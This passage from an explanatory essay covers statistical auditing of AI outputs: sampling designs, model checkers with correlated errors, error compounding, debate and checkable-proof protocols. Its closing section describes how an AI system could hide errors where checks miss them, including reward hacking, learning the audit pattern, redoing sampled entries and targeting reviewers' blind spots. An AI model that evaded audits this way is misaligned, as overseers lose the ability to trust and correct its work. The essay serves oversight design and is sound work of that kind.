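With the weaker checker, the error-rate correction is worse than ignoring the model, because it uses the 300 labels only to measure the checker and discards their direct evidence about the error rate. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate always varies less than the error-rate correction. With the best weight, 300 labels plus the weaker checker give as precise an estimate as about 440 labels alone, and 300 labels plus the stronger checker match about 1,030. In practice the reviewer has to estimate the weight from the same labels, which adds some uncertainty when she has few of them.

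The error-rate correction is still useful when nobody can label the new list and the rates come from an earlier one. The reviewer then has to assume that the checker performs equally well on both.

### Choosing which entries the person checks

If the reviewer read only the entries the model flagged, she would never find the 91 errors among the 4,600 it passed. She can sample some entries at a higher rate than others, as long as every entry has a chance of being selected and she corrects for the unequal rates.

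One way to combine the two is to divide the list into groups, called *strata*, by how confident the AI said it was. Suppose it was very confident about 4,500 entries and less confident about 500, and the reviewer checks a random 150 from each group. She finds 3 errors in the first sample (2%) and 45 in the second (30%). Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the list gives an overall estimate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, whereas pooling the samples would give 16%. The AI's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since it is only used to sort the entries.

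She gets the most precise estimate if the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size times √(e(1 − e)), where *e* is the group's error rate. Here that means about 220 checks in the confident group and 80 in the other. The standard error is then 1.0 points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample of 300.

She doesn't know the error rates beforehand, but a small pilot sample from each group can provide rough ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use ten entries per group and then assign the remaining checks. Averaging all the checks in a group afterwards would bias the result. A group whose pilot happens to be clean gets few further checks, so its lucky pilot dominates the average, while further checks dilute an unlucky one. The average would therefore understate the errors. Choi and colleagues instead count the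 pilot's errors as they are and use only the second sample to estimate the rest of the group:

errors in the group = errors in the pilot + (group size − pilot size) × error rate in the second sample

One test of stratified audits, which group answers by confidence and check some from each group, used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The model was right 80.5% of the time. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.6 points when the checks were divided equally among the groups and 2.5 points when they were divided in proportion to group size. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than ignoring confidence. Most of the answers fell into one or two groups, and equal division put too many checks in the small ones.

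The reviewer might instead favour entries with more influence on the conclusion, such as those for large trials. Suppose she gives each of 100 large trials a one-in-two chance of selection and each of 4,900 small ones a one-in-twenty chance. She reads about 295 papers and finds 10 wrong entries for large trials and 5 for small ones. To keep the estimate unbiased, she counts each error as 1/p errors, where *p* is the chance that she would select that entry:

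10 × 2 + 5 × 20 = 120 wrong entries, or 2.4% of the list

The raw share in her sample, 15 of 295, is about twice as high. The same weights work with a model checker. She multiplies each difference between her mark and the model's by 1/p and adds the sum to the model's total count. The drawback is that each error in a small trial now counts as 20, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate considerably. This may be acceptable if the conclusion weights trials by size, because she learns more about the entries that could change the result.

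She might also want to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. To show that fewer than 10% of the entries are wrong, she needs 29 checks with no errors, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. Each rule on its own would wrongly pass a list with 10% errors less than 5% of the time. But if she starts with the first rule and continues to the next whenever one fails, such a list passes 9% of the time, because it has three chances to pass. To keep the total below 5%, she can choose the stopping points beforehand and divide the 5% among them. If she divides it equally among three points, she needs 39 clean checks to stop at the first one, instead of 29. When a single error settles the matter, as in a proof, she doesn't need these rules and can stop at the first error that nobody can repair.

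### How many labels a model checker saved in a test

Choi and colleagues also tested how much a model checker reduces human work. They had eight models check one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of author and checker, on MMLU-Pro and on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions include images. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels a simple random audit would need for every label needed with the checker and the error-rate correction. If *d* is the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, this ratio is

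r(1 − r)(d − a)² / [r√(d(1 − d)) + (1 − r)√(a(1 − a))]²

A ratio above 1 means that the checker saves human labels. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much weaker model, so 100 labels with the checker were as useful as 145 without it. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the pair's ratio was only 0.25, so the audit needed four times as many human labels as it would have without the checker. On MMMU-Pro, no pair saved labels.

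Even these ratios are optimistic, because the formula assumes unlimited model checks and a person who can label the ideal mix of right and wrong answers without first searching for them. At October 2026 model prices, the best of the six pairs that saved labels reduced the total cost if a human label cost more than about $0.09, and the worst only if it cost more than about $21.55. A careful reading of a drug trial probably costs more than either amount, so the number of labels matters more to the drug reviewer than the price of the model.

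The test covers only the error-rate correction, so its results are less discouraging for model checkers than they look. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, and 70% of its verdicts were correct, which implies that about 41% of the answers it checked were right. With that share of right answers, the error-rate correction would need about four times as many labels as a simple random audit, while the prediction-powered estimate with the best weight would need about 20% fewer than the random audit. Choi and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and multiple-choice answers are easier to mark than most of what an auditor reads. Still, the comparison suggests that a poor checker can save some labels with the right method.

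### When the checker shares the AI's mistakes

A model checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

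Kim and colleagues then used individual models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, let judges assess free-text answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

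similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two different wrong answers counted as a disagreement. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models are also more similar to a good judge, which could explain much of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

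Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They acknowledge that these are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old. More capable judges also tracked true accuracy more closely. A stronger checker may therefore miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors it does miss may be ones that other models miss too.

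*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions among more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer. The answer key could be wrong on some of the 160, which is another reason to have a person look at them.

When the checker shares mistakes with the AI being audited, it catches fewer errors than the reviewer expects. Suppose the checker caught 70% of errors in another model's work but catches only 50% of the drug AI's, because the two models misread the same statistical tests. It then flags 6.8% of the entries, and correcting that figure with the old 70% gives an estimated error rate of 4.2% instead of the true 6%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using true labels to measure error rates separately for each pair of model and judge. The prediction-powered estimate remains unbiased because the reviewer's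 sample comes from the list she is auditing, so shared mistakes only reduce the number of labels it saves her.

A second model checker helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If each checker misses 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of the errors get past both. If the second misses 80% of what the first misses, that rises to 24%. The reviewer can measure the overlap by running both checkers on the errors she found herself.

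### Checking without any true labels

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint, argues that some true labels are needed to estimate *calibration error*, the average gap between an AI's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the AI is 90% confident in every entry and 60% of them are right, the calibration error is 30 points. The argument matters for developers who might want to drop the person's sample altogether as model checkers improve.

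The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, the AI writes the same entries with 90% confidence and the checker gives the same verdicts. In the first world 90% of the entries are right, and in the second 60% are. An estimate that uses no true labels must be the same in both, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 30 points in the second. The estimate is therefore off by at least 15 points in one of them, no matter how many entries the checker reads.

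Wang moves the two worlds as far apart as possible and concludes that the worst-case error is at least 50 points. That figure is slightly too high, because the second world in the proof has accuracy 100 points above confidence, which is impossible if the AI is already 90% confident. The largest possible gap at that confidence is 90 points, with accuracy at zero, so the worst-case error is at least 45 points. The proof also assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually with confidence, which is true in both worlds because their gaps are constant.

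The more important assumption is that the truth can vary while everything the checker sees stays the same. This is reasonable for a drug trial with fabricated data, since the published paper might look no different, but not for the claim that 8 minus 5 is 4, which is always false, as a capable checker can see. Wang's claim that the limit applies to any model judge, however capable, is too strong for questions that the text settles. Unlabeled signals can also be useful in practice, because the limit describes only the worst case. In Wang's tests on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the models' confidence predicted which answers were right.

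The theorem concerns calibration, which takes more labels to measure than an error rate does. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many labels for an error rate and, by Wang's formula, about eight times as many for calibration error. For 14,042 MMLU questions with 16% errors, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.6 points for accuracy and 2.8 points for calibration, although the formula gives about 2.5 for the stated inputs. A reviewer who wants to know how many entries are wrong doesn't need to measure calibration.

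The theorem also doesn't rule out the two-layer audit, because that audit uses true labels. A random sample of 300 entries would contain about 30 errors in the first world above and about 120 in the second, so the reviewer could easily tell the two apart.

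## How errors in the parts reach the conclusion

After estimating an error rate, a reviewer still has to work out how those errors affect the conclusion, which depends on the rule for combining the judgments.

### When every judgment must hold

Suppose a conclusion needs 100 judgments to be right, and each is right 99% of the time regardless of the others. All 100 are then right with probability

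0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Emadi points out that such a solution gets 99 of its 100 steps right on average but is more likely than not to contain an error. He suggests starting training with the sum of the step scores, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to the product.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to ask how long a chain of steps can get. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless chain falls to *s* after about

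ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy, half of all chains contain an error after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the chain ten times longer.

These figures should count only the judgments that the conclusion depends on. In the audit of logic puzzles described earlier, solutions with the right answer contained nearly three unsupported assertions on average, so multiplying over every line would have made them seem very unlikely to be right.

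Even if the errors aren't independent, the chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the parts' chances of failing. This is called the *union bound*. For 100 steps that each fail 1% of the time, the sum is 100%, so the bound is uninformative. With that failure rate, every solution could have exactly one wrong step in a random place, or all the errors could occur in the same 1% of solutions, leaving 99% flawless. The bound becomes useful when the parts are more reliable. With a failure rate of 0.1% per step, at most 10% of solutions contain an error, which is close to the 9.5% that independence would give.

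### Whether errors in long tasks are independent

The exact chance that every step in a chain is right is the product of each step's chance of being right *given that all the earlier ones were right*. The simple power formula works only if that chance is the same at every step.

Sinha and colleagues measured how accuracy changes over successive turns of a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't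 just an early mistake carrying forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy after a long correct history but still did worse after a faulty one. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, and removing the history reduced it.

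The effect did not appear in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success may make a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context, or that such models treat each turn separately. Many leading models now reason before they answer, so the effect may be smaller in current systems. The task is also artificial, although Sinha and colleagues report similar behaviour on benchmarks for AI agents.

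When every step must hold, this kind of dependence matters less than one might expect, because a faulty history can lower accuracy only after the first error, when the conclusion has already failed. Flawless chains are cut short by accuracy falling as the chain gets longer. Multiplying first-step accuracy across all the steps therefore overestimates the share of flawless chains, while using the average accuracy over whole chains can greatly underestimate it. Suppose each chain has 100 steps, 90% of chains have no errors, and the other 10% get a tenth of their steps wrong. The average accuracy is 99%, which multiplied over 100 steps predicts that about 37% of chains are flawless, when 90% are.

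Dependence between errors matters more for rules that tolerate a few errors, because one error can come with enough others to overturn the conclusion. A reviewer who finds a wrong step should therefore read the next few steps, even if those steps don't use its result.

### Voting at every step

A system can also repair errors before they reach the conclusion by answering each step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample answers to a step until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If a sampled answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

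1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

In the chain of 100 steps, each 99% accurate, sampling every step until one answer leads by two votes raises the chance of a flawless result from 37% to 99%. This takes about two samples per step instead of one. The lead needed to maintain that chance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The model made roughly one error per 1,000 steps, which would have meant about a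 thousand errors over the whole puzzle. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, the full run contained no errors.

This was possible partly because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry out a plan known to be good. The right move also had to be the most common answer at every step. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a wrong result from 60% to 77%.

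Repeated samples also had to fail on different steps. In a preliminary test of two runs on 10,000 steps, no step was wrong in both. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time.

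Finally, the votes had to be comparable, and they were because two correct moves match exactly. Two correct summaries of a drug trial hardly ever do. Voting on long answers also takes more computation because few samples are entirely right. At 99% accuracy per step, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on single steps. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that majority voting over complete answers barely lengthened the tasks that models could do.

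*LEAD* (2026), which also uses the Towers of Hanoi, points out that running each step separately has a further benefit, because a model that sees only the current position can't accumulate errors through its history. But such a model also can't detect when an earlier step has corrupted the position it receives. Ought's isolated workspaces had the same weakness.

The drug reviewer could check whether 8 minus 5 is 3 by sampling several answers from the AI and taking the most common one. This is much less promising for judging whether a trial is sound, because a model that gets a statistical method wrong is likely to get it wrong in most of its samples.

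### When a majority is enough

Under the majority rule, the margin determines how much a small audit can establish. Suppose the AI marked 66 of the 99 papers yes. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the drug, so at least 17 of the 66 yes entries are wrong. Ten random checks among the 66 find at least one of these errors 96% of the time. If the AI marked only 50 papers yes, a single wrong entry can make the majority claim false, and ten random checks among the 50 find it only 20% of the time.

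| Entries marked yes | Wrong yes entries needed for a false majority | Chance that 10 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 20% |
| 55 | 6 | 72% |
| 60 | 11 | 89% |
| 66 | 17 | 96% |
| 80 | 31 | 99.5% |

The reviewer should draw only from the papers marked yes, because a paper wrongly marked no can't contribute to a false majority. If she drew her ten from all 99 papers, her chance of finding at least one of the 17 errors would fall from 96% to 86%.

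If the ten clean checks come from 66 yes entries, then at the usual 5% cutoff at most 15 of those entries could be wrong, and the majority would be false only if at least 17 were. So she can accept the conclusion while believing that quite a few of the entries behind it may be wrong. Ten clean checks can't show that the table is nearly free of errors.

One error does not refute the conclusion either. If 17 of the 66 entries were wrong, she would find at most one error in ten checks about 20% of the time, so finding one leaves the matter open. If she had planned 20 checks and found one error, a false majority would be hard to believe, because with 17 wrong entries she would find so few errors less than 1% of the time.

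### Measuring how well a fatal error can hide

A natural measure of a conclusion's *fragility* is the smallest number of wrong judgments that would overturn it, but this number doesn't show where those errors could be. A single error could overturn a conclusion that rests on one decisive trial, or one that rests on a vote of 50 to 49. In the first case the reviewer knows which paper to read, while in the second the wrong judgment could be about any of the 50 papers in the majority.

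Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use a measure that accounts for this, *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Call a set of judgments a *sensitive block* if changing every judgment in it from yes to no, or from no to yes, changes the conclusion. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight w_B of zero or more, such that for every judgment the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1. Then

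ρ = the largest possible value of Σ w_B

If none of the blocks overlap, each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is the number of separate ways to overturn the conclusion. Fractional weights extend this count to blocks that overlap. In a 100-step proof, each step is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 100. With 66 yes entries, every set of 17 is a sensitive block, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 yes entries, ρ is 50, and with a single decisive trial, it is 1.

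This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a sum under limits on other sums, and every linear program has a matching problem called its dual. Here the dual gives a weight *t* of zero or more to each judgment instead of each block, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then

ρ = the smallest possible value of Σ tᵢ

The two values are equal by a standard theorem. The dual also gives a sampling rule, which draws judgment *i* with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false but correct judgments would have led to the right one, the wrong judgments form a sensitive block. Their weights tᵢ sum to at least 1, so each draw picks a wrong judgment with probability at least 1/ρ.

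For the majority vote, the dual gives every yes entry the same weight, so the rule is ordinary random sampling among the yes entries. The rule is more informative when judgments differ in importance. Suppose the conclusion also requires the published trials to be a fair selection of all the trials that researchers ran, and the AI judged that they are. That judgment can overturn the conclusion by itself, so its weight must be 1. Each of the 66 yes entries still has a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 4.9. The reviewer should then draw each yes entry 1.2% of the time and the judgment about fair selection 20% of the time, compared with 1% if she drew uniformly from all 100 judgments. Since she needs to check a judgment only once, in practice she would check the one about fair selection first and spend the rest of her time on the papers.

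### A debate that samples by sensitivity

Li and colleagues use this sampling rule in *AI debate*, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the outcome. One system, here called the defender, proposes an answer, and the other, the challenger, tries to expose a false one. Both know the combining rule and a limit on ρ in advance. A debate proceeds as follows:

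1. The defender splits the claim into sub-claims and marks each true or false. If the combining rule doesn't give the defender's answer, the defender loses.
2. The challenger calculates ρ for these marks. If it exceeds the limit, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one sub-claim using the weights from the dual.
4. The defender splits that sub-claim in the same way, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. The defender wins if the person agrees with its mark.

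If the original answer is false, each round moves from a false claim to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, which catches the defender, is at least 1/ρ^d. Repeating the debate about ρ^d times makes it likely that at least one run catches the defender.

Suppose each claim rests on 99 sub-claims with about two thirds marked true, so that ρ is 4, and the tree has three levels. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, but ρ^d is only 4³ = 64. A single debate catches a false answer at least 1/64 of the time, or 1.6%, so 191 debates, each ending in one human judgment, catch it at least 95% of the time. With ten levels, ρ^d is 4^10, which is over a million, so checking takes far more debates even when the claims have comfortable margins.

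The challenger has to understand how the sub-claims combine, but doesn't have to know which ones are false. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage over the original theory of debate, in which the challenger had to identify the flaw. An honest defender can always win if it can find a suitable decomposition and answer the sub-claims correctly. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, covers the same class of problems but gives weaker guarantees.

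Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for it. Even a checker that sees the entire tree needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε. This holds if the questions at the bottom all differ and the value at every split is at least ρ. With three levels, ρ = 4 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 58 judgments.

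The reason comes from the original linear program. Someone can hide errors in a sensitive block chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B. Each judgment is then in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ, so *m* checks hit the block with probability at most m/ρ, however the checker selects them. In the vote of 50 to 49, this means putting one error in a random yes entry, which ten checks find 20% of the time.

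These results assume that the person's verdict at the bottom is correct. Suppose the person wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. An honest defender then loses 5% of debates, and a dishonest one might lose only 6.5%. Telling those rates apart would take more than 2,000 debates instead of 191. Having a second person recheck every rejection would help, if the two people rarely make the same mistake.

### True conclusions that the rule rejects

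A defender who presents a decomposition that is too sensitive loses, whether or not the claim is true. Without this rule, a dishonest defender could always claim a majority of 50 to 49 and hide one false entry among the 50. But the rule also makes an honest defender lose when 50 of the 99 papers really support the drug.

Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction on arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgments. Their view is persuasive for the drug review, because a reviewer who misjudges 5% of papers would make about five mistakes in reading all 99, so even a complete check couldn't settle a one-vote majority. It would be better to ask the AI for a different argument, such as one that pools the patients from all the sound trials.

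The restriction makes less sense when each step has a definite answer. With a limit of 4, the defender can't present an argument with five steps that must all hold, although mathematicians rely on longer ones. Grouping the steps doesn't help. If the defender divides a 100-step proof into ten parts of ten steps, ρ is 10 at each of two levels, and the product is still 10 × 10 = 100. Raising the limit allows longer proofs but requires more human judgments.

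Training under this rule also gives an AI system an incentive to avoid true conclusions that only a delicate argument supports, because the system loses whenever its argument is delicate. That may be acceptable for high-stakes advice, as long as people take a loss to mean that the claim can't be checked easily and don't treat it as evidence that the claim is false.

Denying a claim can be much easier than defending it. A system's claim that a proof fails because step 7 is wrong has ρ = 1, and a person can settle it by reading step 7.

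### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

Formal proofs can be rewritten to get around this limit. If a proof has 100 steps and one is wrong, checking one step at random finds the error 1% of the time. In the 1990s, Arora, Safra and others showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that an attempt to prove a false statement looks wrong in a large share of places. To check one of these *probabilistically checkable proofs*, a checker reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any attempted proof of a false statement at least half the time. The chance that ten independent rounds all accept an attempted proof of a false statement is less than 0.1%.

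The main tool is an encoding that magnifies small differences. For the drug table, it writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, finds the polynomial of degree at most 98 that passes through the 99 values, and lists that polynomial's values at 9,800 points. It uses arithmetic with remainders to keep the numbers small. Two different polynomials of degree at most 98 agree at no more than 98 points, so changing a single entry in the table changes at least 99% of the values in the list.

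A dishonest author could write down a list that doesn't come from any polynomial, so the checker also tests, at a few random points, whether the list is close to a proper encoding and whether the encoded steps obey the rules of the proof. The rules can be written as equations between the steps, and an equation that fails for one step then fails at most of the encoding's points.

The rewritten proof is longer than the original and unreadable to a person, but a program can do both the rewriting and the checking. When a checker such as Lean has time to read the whole proof, it gives certainty, so there is little reason to sample. Rewriting helps when reading the whole proof would take too long even for a program. It also requires a formal proof, and a drug review isn't one.

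### When the steps are human judgments

Nobody can write an equation for whether a person would find a drug trial sound. Theorists represent such a judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. An AI could encode its 99 claimed judgments and prove that it counted them correctly. But a table with one false entry also has a valid encoding, so the false judgment doesn't spread, and someone still has to read the paper behind that judgment to find the error.

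In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore consider *ε-robust* computations, whose result stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Their method needs only a single AI that nobody has to trust, whereas debate needs two, one of which must be honest.

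Their simplest protocol for computations in which later questions can depend on earlier answers has three parts. The AI runs the computation, writes down every question and answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list afterwards. It then proves, with methods related to probabilistically checkable proofs, that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε places at random, has the AI reveal those questions and answers, and puts the same questions to the oracle. If the result is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be wrong, so the checker misses all of them with probability at most

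(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e² ≈ 14%

In the drug table with 66 yes answers, changing 16 of the 99 entries can't overturn the majority. That makes ε about 0.16, so the protocol requires 13 checks, about as many as for a longer list with the same split. The reviewer doesn't need the fingerprint or the proof for a table this short, because she can count the entries herself. They become useful when the list is too long for her to read or when each question depends on earlier answers.

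Treating all answers alike can require far more checks than necessary. Li and colleagues point out that robustness of this kind implies a low value of their measure, ρ, which also allows some judgments to matter more than others. In the earlier example, the conclusion needs both a majority and a fair selection of trials. One wrong judgment about the selection overturns it, so ε must be below 1/100, and the formula requires more than 200 random checks of only 100 judgments. Yet ρ is only 4.9, because the reviewer knows which judgment to check first. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method, however, can handle a long computation fixed in advance without the multiplication of work at every level that occurs in debate.

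Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making more tasks robust through redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random errors. If each person is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Redundancy helps much less when errors fall in the worst possible places. Suppose a conclusion requires all of 100 steps to hold, and three people judge each step. Two wrong answers about the same step are enough to overturn the conclusion, and two out of 300 is a smaller share than the one out of 100 that is enough when one person judges each step. So redundancy at each step can make the human verdicts more reliable without making the whole argument easier to check by sampling. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to formalise the idea and which realistic tasks are robust enough.

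They also consider oracles with the mathematical structure that makes encoding work. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single query at a random point is enough, even when the computation isn't robust. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, so this might help check an AI that answers questions from a fixed collection of trial reports. There is no reason to think human judgment has this structure.

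*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, a follow-up by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), replaces the cryptography with the ability to save an AI model's state and return to it. The AI computes an encoding of the entire record but doesn't send it. To read each symbol, the checker restores the model to its state just after it computed the record and asks for that symbol. The model can't adjust its answer to fit the checker's other questions because it has no trace of them. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

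Guan and colleagues tested this by replacing human judgment with a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computations used between 256 and about 67 million such guesses. Across this range, the checker needed a median of about 76 guesses of its own, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. If those were independent draws, 76 would be enough only if about 30% of the computation's guesses had to be wrong to produce a false result. In the drug review, a smaller share of wrong answers could produce a false result, and people answer the same question less consistently than a program does. Checking took less computing time than direct evaluation only for computations with more than about seven million guesses, although that matters less when each answer takes an hour of an expert's time.

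Both protocols assume that someone can write down the computation in advance, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi list the case where nobody can do this as another open problem. The drug reviewer can write down "count the papers and check whether the answer is yes for most of them", but she couldn't write down the computation of an AI that decides for itself what evidence to look for and how much each piece should count.

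## When the system's errors are placed where checks miss them

Most of the errors in the earlier examples were accidents. An AI system can also put its errors where a reviewer is unlikely to find them. It might do this deliberately, or because its training rewarded whatever got past the checks, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

### What random sampling withstands

The chance that ten random checks miss every error in the drug table doesn't depend on which entries are wrong. The AI therefore gains nothing by choosing where to put its errors, as long as it can't predict the sample or change the table afterwards.

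If a reviewer always reads the ten shortest papers, a system that has learned this from earlier audits can put all its errors in the other 89 entries, where she will never find them. Choosing the papers at random doesn't prevent this if the AI can see the list of selected papers before it finishes the table.

An AI can also exploit unequal sampling rates. In the audit of 5,000 entries, the reviewer favoured the large trials. An AI that knows this will put its errors in the small ones, where each entry has only a 5% chance of being read. If she drew the same number of papers uniformly, every entry would have a 5.9% chance. Unequal rates make sense against an adversary only if errors in the entries she favours could do more damage, as in the sampling rule based on sensitivity.

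The AI must also finish the output before the reviewer draws the sample. If she announces her ten papers, asks the AI to explain its entries for them, and it can redo those ten with more care, she learns nothing about the other 89 from ten clean checks. For a table, she can save a copy before she draws. Follow-up questions are harder, because the AI hasn't written the answers yet. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a rule for this called *cross-examination*. Whenever an AI makes a statement, someone saves a copy of the model. An opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is under examination. The AI therefore has to settle the meaning of an ambiguous term in advance or risk contradicting itself, because it can no longer pick whichever meaning suits the current question.

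Neither precaution helps against errors that the reviewer can't recognise. If she catches 80% of errors on average but only 20% of those involving an unfamiliar statistical method, a system that has learned this will make errors of that kind. Against an adversarial system, the relevant detection rate is the one for the errors she is worst at finding.

### When an audit deters errors

An audit can also prevent errors by making them costly. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited time faces someone who might gain by breaking a rule, as in tax auditing. Let *a* be the probability that the audit covers a particular judgment, *d* the detection rate, *L* the penalty for a detected error and *G* the gain from making it. A deliberate error then earns G − a·d·L on average, so the audit deters it if

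a · d · L > G

If detection also cancels the gain, *L* includes that loss.

If ten of 99 entries are checked and the checks catch 80% of the errors in them, a·d is about 0.08, so the penalty must be more than 12 times the gain. If they catch only 20%, it must be about 50 times the gain.

Errors are easier to deter when the system must make many of them to gain anything. Suppose it gains only by producing a false majority of yes entries, and the reviewer draws her ten checks from the papers marked yes. With 50 yes entries, one wrong entry can be enough, and she catches it 16% of the time, so the penalty must be more than six times the gain. With 66 yes entries, a false majority requires 17 wrong ones. She catches at least one of them 91% of the time, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough.

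The reviewer also has to keep checking. If months of audits find no errors, she will be tempted to spend the time on something else, and if she does, the system can again benefit from making errors. She should set the audit rate in advance and stick to it even when the system's record is perfect.

The condition assumes that the system's behaviour responds to the penalty. For an AI model, the penalty is usually a low reward in training. The model doesn't have to calculate anything, because training makes behaviour rarer if it gets less reward on average. But this works only if the behaviour occurs often enough in training for the reviewer to catch it sometimes. Penalties fail for a system that behaves well in training and differently in use, and for one that can gain so much from a single error that no later penalty matters. They also don't prevent unintentional errors. If the reviewer's false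 alarms bring the same penalty, the system may learn to write claims too vague to mark wrong.

Experiments on oversight methods usually measure how often the judge ends up with the right answer, which says little about deterrence. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. If the AI is usually truthful, this judge is usually right, but the AI has no incentive to stay truthful. They propose measuring the advantage of telling the truth:

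log(judge's belief in the AI when it argues for the true answer) − log(judge's belief in it when it argues for the false one)

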